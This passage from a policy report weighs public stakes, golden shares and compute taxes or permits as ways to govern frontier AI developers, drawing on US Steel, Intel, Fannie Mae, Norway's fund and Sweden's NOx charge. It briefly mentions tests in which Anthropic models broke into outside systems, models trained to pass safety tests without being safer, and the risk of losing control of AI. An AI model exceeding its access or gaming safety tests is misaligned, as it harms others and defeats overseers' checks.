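| Golden share with a veto over release | $0 | Any at all | Yes |

The golden share is the best option here, but its holder might insist on fixes that aren't worth making. If a delay cost $4 billion and prevented only $1 billion of expected harm, society would lose $3 billion, but the holder would lose nothing. A sensible law would make the holder publish an estimate of the harm a delay would prevent and show that it exceeds the cost of the delay.

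A diversified fund, as OpenAI suggests, would have some reason to prevent an AI disaster even if it cared only about returns, because a disaster would damage the rest of its portfolio. Suppose the fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other company. The delay would still cost it $0.2 billion, but the fix would save it up to $0.45 billion, depending on how much of the harm fell on companies rather than on people. The fund would come out ahead if companies bore more than 44% of the harm. It would still need votes or a veto to act on this.

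Officials also wanted a different answer about tariffs, and a passive 5% stake would give them no new way to press for it. A fund with half the votes could help dismiss a chief executive who refused, so managers would probably agree, perhaps after one phone call from a public director, with no board meeting or published vote. Under the Sanders bill's terms, the fund could find it easier to get this political change than the safety fix.

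### The arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Reason objects that the two aims conflict, because a company that acts against its financial interests can hardly stay profitable. This objection is too strong, since the invented developer's delay costs less than half of 1% of the company's value, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept lower returns in exchange for a public voice. A better objection to Sanders's case is that the public doesn't need to own half of a company to say no to it, because a licence can forbid a dangerous release without making the government a shareholder in companies like Nvidia.

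Sam Altman argues for a public stake mainly as a way to share the gains. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", which fits well with a stake that brings in income and leaves safety to the law. But, as Axios noted, the government would then have a financial interest whenever it considered limiting an OpenAI release.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) goes much further. It proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities. The laboratories could cooperate instead of competing, and train large models only when the public benefit justified the cost.

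Full ownership would remove the problem of decisions that never reach the board, since the state would make all of them. But neither company has failed, and state ownership would not eliminate accidents, since government testers in Britain had one with Mythos 5. The proposal would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels, and it acknowledges that some would leave for private laboratories. Those laboratories could then pull ahead with many of the best staff.

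David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warns that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that a government AI could "rewrite history" and "enforce ideological conformity" (quoted in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His argument is much weaker against a passive fund, which can't give orders. Officials can also pressure developers without owning shares, as the informal approval of models in 2026 shows. But he is right about the Sanders bill as it stands, because it would give public directors broad goals and legal immunity without limiting their influence over a model's output. A short, closed list of reserved matters would answer much of his objection.

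Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that any limits would be enough. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and Leddy reports DeHaven's view that it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a law passed by Congress can bring openness and conflict-of-interest rules that private deals lack. Those rules would stop a commissioner from getting rich on a bad decision, but Congress would still have a conflict of interest if it had promised voters a yearly payment from the same companies' profits.

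## What state ownership has done in other strategic industries

Governments have owned power plants, waterworks, carmakers and mortgage companies for long enough to test whether rules can make public owners behave properly. The evidence on safety comes mostly from studies that each cover many plants, while the evidence on political use comes from a handful of companies. The political evidence therefore shows what officials can do with a stake more clearly than how often they do it.

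### Whether public owners run safer plants

American pollution and drinking-water laws apply to public and private operators alike, so the two are easy to compare. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They chose these facilities because public and private ones do much the same work, and used regression to control for size, past violations, local population, state and year.

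| Outcome | Public operators, compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an air-pollution rule | About 9% more often | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more often | Yes |
| Water violations that threaten health | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | About 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
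| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a typical year, and public ownership raised that rate by roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public operators still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems (2008) that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think the study's detailed results agree with theirs. Public operators may also get the harder jobs, such as supplying towns that no private company wants to serve.

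Neither study concluded that public operators were safer, so a legislator shouldn't expect ownership alone to make a company more careful. The finding about testing is probably the most relevant to AI. A dirty river can cause a health violation at a well-run utility, but a missed test is usually management's fault. Public control of AI also depends heavily on companies testing their models and reporting the results.

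Research on nuclear power addresses a related worry, that owners who want profit will cut corners. For four decades regulated utilities owned every US power reactor, and their returns depended little on how efficiently they ran the plants. Beginning in the late 1990s, they sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years, so that industry-wide improvements would not look like an effect of the sales. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants produced more electricity.

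Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), explains that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that has to shut down earns nothing. But most of the companies that sold reactors were also private, since American "public utilities" usually belong to investors. The study is therefore weak evidence about state ownership, although it is good evidence about the effect of how owners earn their money.

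It also applies to AI only in part. A reactor's owner loses money as soon as something goes wrong, but the hypothetical developer bears none of the harm its model would do and loses money only if it fixes the defect. Its incentives would be closer to the reactor owner's if it had to stop selling the model after every serious incident.

### The owner-regulator conflict

Konisky and Teodoro attribute their results to the incentives of both sides, which can have this effect without anyone being corrupt. The same thing could happen if the US government owned half of the hypothetical developer while a separate safety agency regulated it.

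1. The government acquires an interest in the company's success. Half of a $900 billion developer is worth $450 billion, and voters may be expecting a yearly payment from it.
2. The agency finds the defect and wants the three-month fix, which would cost the public fund $2 billion. A president who could ignore a private company's loss now has to explain a public one.
3. The agency's penalties become less useful. If it fines the company $1 billion, the fund bears half of the fine, and the government is partly paying itself. If it threatens to close the company, it threatens the fund's largest asset.
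4. The company can appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings and court cases about the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.
5. The agency's staff learn from defeats like that and bring fewer cases. The company expects them to, and takes less care.

Some of these steps would apply less strongly to a part-owned AI developer than to a city waterworks. A developer has competitors, and it can raise money from investors without asking voters to pay higher bills. A government with a 5% stake would lose too little money from the delay for most presidents to notice, and one with only a golden share would lose none, although politicians can care about a company for other reasons, such as jobs.

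The usual remedy is to separate the two roles. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) recounts that one new agency took over developing the technology and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. But a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents then overwhelmed the new commission's staff. A split also can't stop a president who controls both agencies from siding with the owner.

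### The golden share in US Steel

In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion, on condition that the US government received a golden share. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) listed the decisions that need consent:

- reducing the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- changing US Steel's name or headquarters
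- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs abroad
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign suppliers.

The holder also appoints one director. Plant safety is not on the list, though neither side has published the full agreement.

The administration used its new power within three months. According to Fortune (2025), US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, although it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected, and the company dropped the plan. *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (Associated Press) reports that the White House then said Lutnick had told the company Trump would use the golden share.

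Lutnick gave a different impression at an event marking a year since the sale. Asked whether the government had used the share, he indicated that it had not needed to and called its approach "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He said the chief executive could settle a question with him or the president in a short phone call. Both accounts could be true if a threat was enough at Granite City. A law that only made the holder of an AI golden share publish its vetoes would miss this kind of influence, so it should also require the holder to record any request it makes to the company.

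The share was meant to keep steel plants open, so what happened at Granite City was not in itself an abuse, but it is unclear who holds the power. While Trump is president, the listed decisions need the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments would decide. The White House told Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the agreement names only Trump. In November 2025, Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

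*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, defends the government's golden share in the company. It argues that a golden share makes a company weigh the national interest and is more flexible than a fixed ban, because managers can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. That flexibility could be useful for AI, where a fixed rule may soon be out of date.

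According to the comment, courts can't review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security, and a challenge to the terms would probably fail because the executive branch also defines the threat. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. An AI golden share would need a narrower legal basis that lets a judge check whether a veto really concerned safety.

The steelmaker's safety record since the deal is weak evidence for or against the share. On 11 August 2025, two months after the agreement took effect, a gas explosion at US Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people and injured 11. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), a federal body that investigates such accidents, found that workers had cleaned valves with pressurised water for at least three years without a written procedure. The valve that burst dated from 1953 and was made of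 brittle cast iron, and staff worked in rooms less than 20 feet above the gas pipes. All of these problems predated the golden share, but nothing on the disclosed list would have let the government demand that the company fix them.

On 21 November, the day after appointing Shapiro, Trump gave coke plants two more years to comply with a 2024 air-pollution rule. The rule would have made Clairton monitor benzene, which causes cancer, at the edge of its site. Trump said in his proclamation, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources* (2025), that the necessary technology was not available and that the exemption served national security. US Steel had asked for the exemption and welcomed it, according to The Allegheny Front's *Trump reverses course on coke oven rule for toxic air pollution*. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the whole industry at about $4 million a year,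 while the industry claimed billions. *Trump admin flip-flops again on coke industry break* (Reilly, 2025) reported that Trump's own appointees at the agency had earlier decided the relief was unnecessary.

The golden share probably didn't cause the exemption, since almost a dozen coke plants received it and the administration had given similar relief to 68 coal-fired power plants. But the case shows how the owner-regulator conflict can arise without a financial stake. The person who held a share meant to keep steel plants running also decided whether those plants could delay complying with a health rule. Insurance Journal's *Board Calls for US Steel to Address Safety Issues* (2025) reported that the administration also wanted to abolish the board investigating the explosion, arguing that other agencies did the same work.

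### The stake in Intel

The government's 9.9% stake in Intel is passive on paper, but officials put heavy pressure on the company to get it. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court documents about the August 2025 deal, first reported by WIRED. Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he added that a refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. Earlier that month, Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

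Intel's board minutes described the terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing and calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the company's grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December. Whatever the court decides, the documents are a reason to be wary of any stake in an AI developer that officials obtain by private agreement.

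Lutnick promised at the time that the government would not meddle in Intel's business, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that a year later Tan called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and Lutnick approved. The government had no right to be consulted, but a chief executive may still think it wise to ask a shareholder that also sets tariffs and export rules.

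The relationship has also helped Intel. In the month of the deal, Trump and Lutnick urged Apple to have some of its chips made in Intel's plants while Apple was seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). In December 2025 Intel put one of Trump's economic advisers in charge of its government affairs, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025).

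Favouritism of this kind would be a serious problem in AI, because developers compete directly and the government that owned shares in them would also review their models. If it owned 5% of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, delaying an Anthropic release could raise the value of its shares. Giving the fund equal stakes in all the developers would remove the incentive to favour one developer over another, but not the incentive to go easy on the whole industry.

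Taxpayers' gain on the government's Intel shares has been large but unsteady. The shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). That is still well above the $8.9 billion in grants the government exchanged for them. The rescue of General Motors after 2008 went worse. Fortune reported that the government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker for roughly 60% of its shares and lost about $10 billion when it sold them.

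### China's 1% shares

Chinese officials have used very small holdings, which the government calls special management shares, to gain influence within internet companies. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China, which holds licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. One of the three was a fund set up under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The new shareholder appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the social network Weibo.

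This 1% stake came with more formal power than the US government's 9.9% of Intel because it carried a board seat. It also made the internet regulator a part-owner of a company it regulates. Unlike an American safety agency policing a company that the Treasury part-owns, the Chinese regulator has no conflict to resolve, since it wants the same control over content as an owner and as a regulator.

It's hard to tell how much control the Chinese government gains from its shares in technology companies. ByteDance has said that Chinese law requires the arrangement for its news licences and that it doesn't affect TikTok abroad. The regulator could already order companies to delete posts, and separate rules govern what Chinese AI models may say. A state-appointed director probably gives the government early knowledge of a company's plans and a chance to object in private. An American president who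 made private requests of a company would face courts and newspapers that Chinese officials don't, but they could act only if somebody revealed the request.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. When they came close to collapse in September 2008, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took over running them. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion and received the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares. Officials meant the arrangement to be temporary, but it was still in place at the start of 2026.

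The government soon began using Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a source of revenue. In 2011 Congress made them charge higher fees on new loans to help pay for a payroll tax cut. In 2012 the Treasury changed the terms of its investment to receive nearly all of their profits, and it has since collected far more than it put in. Neither decision was meant to make the mortgage market safer. If the government owned half of the AI industry, Congress could similarly raise chatbot subscription prices to fund unrelated policies.

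Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's independence from politicians has varied with the person in charge of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which controls them. In 2012 the Obama administration wanted the companies to forgive part of struggling homeowners' mortgage debt. Edward DeMarco, a career official who was the agency's acting director, refused because he thought it would not be worth the cost to taxpayers, and he stayed in the job until 2014. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a president could dismiss the agency's director at will.

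In 2025 Trump's appointee, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced many of their directors. He also referred several of the president's opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud, which they denied. In January of 2026, an election year, Trump announced $200 billion of mortgage-bond purchases to lower mortgage rates, and Pulte said the two companies would make them.

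The companies were taking on more risk for a political goal, and the agency responsible for limiting that risk was pursuing the same goal. Lower mortgage rates are a legitimate aim, and a president of either party might have wanted the same purchases. The Sanders bill would protect its seven commissioners from dismissal without good reason, much as the law once protected the housing agency's director. If the courts removed that protection too, a future president could replace the people who vote half the shares of every large AI company.

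### How Norway keeps its distance

Norway's oil fund, worth around $2 trillion, owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Its rules make political use difficult. Under parliament's supervision, the finance ministry sets a mandate to seek the highest return at an acceptable level of risk. An arm of the central bank, rather than ministers, chooses the investments. The fund invests only outside Norway, so politicians can't use it to save a local factory, and it can't hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. It publishes how it will vote before shareholder meetings. A separate ethics council can recommend selling a company's shares, but the central bank's board decides.

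Because of these rules, the fund rarely gets its way against a determined management. It held about 1% of Tesla's shares when it voted against Elon Musk's pay packages in 2024 and 2025, and shareholders approved both. Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia are among its largest holdings, yet it has no say in when any of them releases an AI model. If the fund sells shares in protest, another investor buys them.

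Even this distance was hard to maintain when large technology companies were involved. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies, on which its returns heavily depend. An American fund that held only AI companies would have much more of its money at stake, and probably more reason to relax its own rules.

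A fund on Norwegian terms with 1.5% of the hypothetical developer would lose only $60 million from the three-month delay, but it could not secure the fix or change the answer about tariffs. If a legislator gave someone else a veto over safety decisions, the fund would only collect money for the public, which a tax could do without state ownership.

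## Setting the base and rate of a compute tax

A compute tax would raise public money from AI without making the government a shareholder, so an official who delayed a release would not reduce the value of a public investment. The tax would make models safer only if it changed what developers do, which depends on its design. Legislators have to choose the base (what they tax), who pays, the rate and how to use the money.

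*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes three purposes for such a tax: to discourage harmful activity by making it more expensive, to redistribute AI's gains to people AI harms, or to pay for the officials who oversee the industry. Most proposals in Congress aim mainly at redistribution. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described plans ranging from a tax on tokens (the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes) to a tax on data centres' energy use, and named Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry. One bill would spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

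These purposes can conflict. When a corrective tax works, companies stop the harmful activity and pay less, which leaves less money for child care if the tax is meant to fund it.

### What to tax and who pays

Computing power attracts legislators because officials can find and count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that suppliers can withhold it from particular users and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several ways to tax computing power, including chip taxes that importers and data-centre operators would pay and token taxes that would fall on AI companies and their business customers. The main options differ in what they cover and how a developer could avoid them.

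| Base | Who pays | What the tax reaches | How a developer could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Importers or data-centre operators | Computing for any purpose | Keep old chips longer, or run new ones abroad |
| Training operations | Developer | Training only | Split a run into parts below the threshold |
| Computing time | Whoever rents it | Training and use on rented machines | Build its own data centre |
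| Electricity | Data-centre operator | Everything the building does, AI or not | Buy more efficient chips, or move |
| Tokens sold | Customer or AI company | Customers' use | Do more work internally, where it sells nothing |

A token tax is the weakest of these options for safety. It would have raised nothing from the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, because nobody was buying the tokens. A tax on training operations would cover the development of dangerous abilities, but Faivre and Cen warn that taxing all training would discourage ordinary businesses from adapting a model to their own needs. A size threshold would exempt those businesses but give developers a reason to stay just under it.

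The rate can be a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per unit. With a percentage, the tax is higher for an hour on a new chip, which is worth more than an hour on an old one. But a percentage doesn't work when a company uses its own machines, because there is no sale to set a price. To tax those companies, a legislator would need a fixed amount per hour or per kilowatt-hour.

The company that owes the tax may not be the one that bears it. A data-centre operator can charge AI developers more, and the developers can charge their customers more. Faivre and Cen point out that passing on a corrective tax can be fine, since higher prices also reduce demand for the harmful activity. It is a bigger problem for a tax meant to redistribute, because the customers paying more might include the people the tax is meant to help.

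### The formula for a corrective tax

A company gains *B*(*x*) from an amount *x* of some activity, and the activity does *H*(*x*) of harm to other people. Left alone, the company keeps expanding until one more unit brings it no extra gain. Society would be better off if it stopped earlier, at the amount *x*\* where the gain from one more unit equals the harm from one more unit. A tax of *t* on each unit makes the company stop there if

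*t* = *H*′(*x*\*),

where *H*′ means the harm from one more unit. If another litre of diesel does 50 cents of harm, a tax of 50 cents a litre discourages the trips that are worth less to the driver than the harm they cause.

Unlike the harm from diesel, the harm from a frontier model, *H*(*x*, *a*), depends on both computing power *x* and care *a*. A tax on *x* gives a developer a reason to use less computing power but not to take more care. The hypothetical developer's $3 billion training run would do $10 billion of expected harm if the company released the model with the defect, or $3.33 per dollar of computing power. With the fix, the same run would do 33 cents of expected harm per dollar, so no single tax rate can be right for both cases.

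Two training runs of equal size could pose very different risks, since one might produce a model for designing proteins and the other an agent that could break into computers. Much of the danger also comes from things other than the run. The Anthropic break-ins, for example, happened partly because of an open internet connection, which would not appear in a count of chips or operations.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

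Sweden shows how a corrective tax can work when officials can measure the harmful substance itself. In 1992 it began charging large power stations, waste incinerators and industrial boilers for emitting nitrogen oxides, which acidify lakes and damage people's health. The charge was 40 kronor a kilogram until 2008 and has been 50 since. Plants must measure their emissions continuously, and a plant that breaks the measurement rules must report a higher, calculated figure.

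The state returns nearly all the money to the same plants, in proportion to the useful energy each one produces. In 2024 a plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours would have received about 861,000 kronor. If it emitted 0.10 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it would have paid 500,000 kronor, for a net gain of 361,000. If it emitted 0.30 kilograms, it would have paid 1.5 million, for a net loss of 639,000.

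NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the charge's first three years and by about half by 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner's *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (2010). They were 176 in 2024, about 57% below the starting level, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025).

The charge probably caused much of this, though not all. Emission limits for individual plants, which Sweden began setting in 1988, stayed in force alongside the charge. But nitrogen oxide emissions from industrial processes outside the charge fell by only about 18% after 1990, while those from industrial combustion halved, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues,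 2015) also found that the charge significantly increased the use of equipment that cleans the gases after combustion.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner reported that about a third of the early emission cuts cost the plants almost nothing. Once operators had to monitor their emissions continuously, they could adjust the combustion to reduce them. Other companies responded less than the price alone would predict. In 1996 the pulp and paper plants in one survey emitted 336 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, although cutting to about 250 would have saved them money. Their managers may have had more urgent problems to deal with.

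The improvement has also stalled since the 2010s. This may be partly because the charge has not risen since 2008 and inflation has eroded its value. Total emissions fell only about 10% between 2000 and 2024, because the plants produced 27% more energy.

Sweden's refund would be harder to copy in AI. When a plant pollutes more, it adds to the pool of money that everyone shares, and gets a little of its own payment back. Its incentive to cut a kilogram is therefore

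*t* × (1 − its share of total output).

Under Sweden's refunded emission charge, no owner ever produced more than 12% of total output, so even the largest kept at least 88% of the incentive that an unrefunded tax would give. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, concluded that with many producers a refunded charge gives essentially the same incentive as a tax, and polluters resist it less. If a compute tax were refunded the same way, five equal frontier developers would each keep 80% of the incentive, and a developer with half the market would keep only 50%.

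A refund also needs a common measure of output. Swedish plants all produce useful energy, but a token from a small, cheap model isn't the same product as one from the most capable model. Harm is even harder to measure. A chimney meter records emissions in kilograms every hour, while a model's chance of causing a disaster is an estimate, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative".

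### A flat tax and a risk-rated charge

A 10% tax on the hypothetical developer's computing power would come to $0.3 billion. The company would owe that whether it released the model with the defect or delayed for three months to fix it, so skipping the fix would still save it $4 billion. A higher flat rate would raise more money but leave that saving unchanged.

A risk-rated charge would be higher for the defective model than for the fixed one. To change the company's choice, the difference would have to exceed the $4 billion cost of the fix, which is more than the $3 billion the company spent on computing power.

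| Charge | With the defect | After the fix | Extra cost of skipping the fix | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 10% of compute cost | $0.3bn | $0.3bn | $0 | Skip the fix |
| Flat 100% | $3bn | $3bn | $0 | Skip the fix |
| 100% with the defect, 10% without | $3bn | $0.3bn | $2.7bn | Skip the fix |
| Equal to expected harm | $10bn | $1bn | $9bn | Fix |

A charge equal to expected harm would be 333% of the compute cost with the defect and 33% without it. Such a tax would be a compute tax in name only, because the amount owed would depend almost entirely on the risk rating.

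A flat tax might slightly discourage safety work, which also uses chips. If the hypothetical developer had monitored its whole run as OpenAI now monitors its own work, it would have needed a fifth more computing power, which would have cost $0.6 billion and added $60 million in tax. A legislator could exempt monitoring, but companies would then have a reason to label other work as monitoring.

### Who would set the rating

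To set a risk-rated charge, an assessor would have to decide whether the model had a 2% or a 0.2% chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The assessor would need to test the model before its release, see the company's own results and apply a published standard. The company would want a deadline and a right of appeal, because the answer would change its charge by $9 billion. A licensing office needs all of these too, so a legislator who chose a risk-rated charge to avoid creating one would still have to create most of it.

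The risk rating would have to be fairly accurate. If the assessor put the defective model's risk at just 0.5%, and the fix still removed 90% of that risk, the fix would lower the charge by only $2.25 billion and the company would skip it.

Faivre and Cen discuss a simpler version, in which companies pay less if their models do well on specified safety tests, so officials wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster. But a company could train its models to pass those tests without making them much safer, so officials would have to keep changing the tests and checking for such training.

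A charge still differs from a licence because a company can pay it and release the model anyway. If a race with a rival raised the cost of the fix to $10 billion, the developer would rather pay the extra $9 billion in charges, whereas a licensing office could refuse the release. The refusal would be a mistake only if the $10 billion were mostly a real loss to society rather than profit passing to the rival. Paying the charge would not undo a disaster, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as the price of carrying on, which they consider especially worrying where the harm is irreversible.

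The rating would also give officials a way to apply political pressure. A flat tax gives them nothing to bargain with when they want a model to answer differently about tariffs. An official who could move a model from the low charge to the high one could threaten the company with a $9 billion loss, more than double what it would lose from a three-month delay. The company might change the answer rather than risk the higher charge.

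### Tradable compute permits

Permits fix the amount of an activity and let the market set the price. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes that a regulator cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs in each period and require developers to hold permits for what they use. The regulator would auction the permits, and developers could trade them. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

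Suppose the multiplier for the hypothetical developer's model were 1 with the fix and 4 without it. The company would need permits for $3 billion of computing power with the fix and $12 billion without it. Skipping the fix would cost more than $4 billion if permits traded above about 44 cents per dollar of computing power. If the multiplier without the fix were 2, the price would have to exceed about $1.33.

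No one can guarantee the price of compute permits. The European Union issued too many permits after it launched its carbon market in 2005, and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. A slump in AI investment could also crash the price of compute permits and remove the incentive to fix the model. The regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum price.

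Timing is harder, because a developer needs permits when it starts a run but may find the defect only at the end. The regulator could set the first multiplier from the company's record, then revise it after testing and require more permits before release. Officials would again be deciding the conditions for a release. The market would also be small, with perhaps five buyers compared with thousands in carbon markets, and a rich developer could buy extra permits to keep them from its rivals.

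Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer of control among several. Christoph also warns that developers could split their work to stay below the threshold and governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. But unlike a flat tax, a cap would put a firm limit on how much frontier training happens in a given period.

### Slowing development or moving compute to safety work

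A compute tax could also make AI safer by slowing the whole industry, good and bad models alike. If the hypothetical developer kept its budget at $3 billion, under a 10% tax it could buy about $2.73 billion of computing power, 9% less than without the tax. But the developer might also become less careful, because it could cut safety work along with everything else.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this problem as a race:

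1. Each developer buys computing power at the same price and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ).
2. Its performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β. The exponent β measures how well performance improves with more computing power.
3. Its safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponent α measures how well safety work improves with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.
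4. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner takes the prize, unless a disaster happens, in which case everyone pays.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. In the paper's example, α and β are both 0.5, so θ must exceed 1. If a tax made every developer halve both kinds of work, the odds of avoiding a disaster would rise by about 19% with θ at 1.5, because the systems would be much easier to make safe. With θ at 0.5, the odds would fall by about 16%, because the lost safety work would matter more.

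A legislator can't tell from the model which case is real. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which larger language models became both more helpful and less harmful, as a possible sign that cheaper computing power could sometimes help safety. That research predates models that can act for hours on outside systems, so it is weak evidence about the ones that worry people now. The theoretical model's results also come from solving it for many sets of numbers, so they are robust patterns rather than proofs.

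The paper also considers subsidizing a single developer. If a government made computing power cheap enough for one company, its rivals could no longer compete, the company could concentrate on safety, and the chance of a disaster would become as small as the government liked. A modest subsidy could instead raise the risk by giving rivals more reason to cut corners. Subsidizing one company would be dangerous in practice, since officials would be choosing the AI industry's winner, and the company might race ahead even with no competitors.

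In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts with a regulator who can decide how one lab uses its computing power. The lab initially spends 50% of it on research that makes models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from a model that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. Safety research does more good early because it lowers the danger at every later date. The regulator limits how much service customers lose, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay represents the threat of a rival overtaking the lab.

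If the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same shift cuts it to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. These percentages depend on judgments about a scenario, so they are better evidence about the value of starting early than about the actual level of danger.

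Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Customers should give it up if the lab could quickly switch its research chips to serving them once the race was over, because customers would lose a lot with every month of delay. Capability research should contribute if the chips would be hard to switch, or if research already takes most of the lab's computing power. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, above the 64% research share at which Gan's answer changes.

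As a rough guide to choosing the base, a tax on tokens would take resources mainly from customers, while a tax on training would take them from capability research. Gan's result for that lab favours taxing training. But either tax would bring these benefits only if it paid for safety research. Making the industry slightly smaller would do much less, because research speed in Gan's scenario depends on the square root of computing power. The 9% cut in computing power from a 10% tax would therefore slow research by only about 5%.

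Directing the money is also difficult, because officials would have to tell safety research from capability research, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. Gan's regulator simply sets the shares, which is closer to a licence condition than to a tax.

### Virginia's tax and the risk of moving

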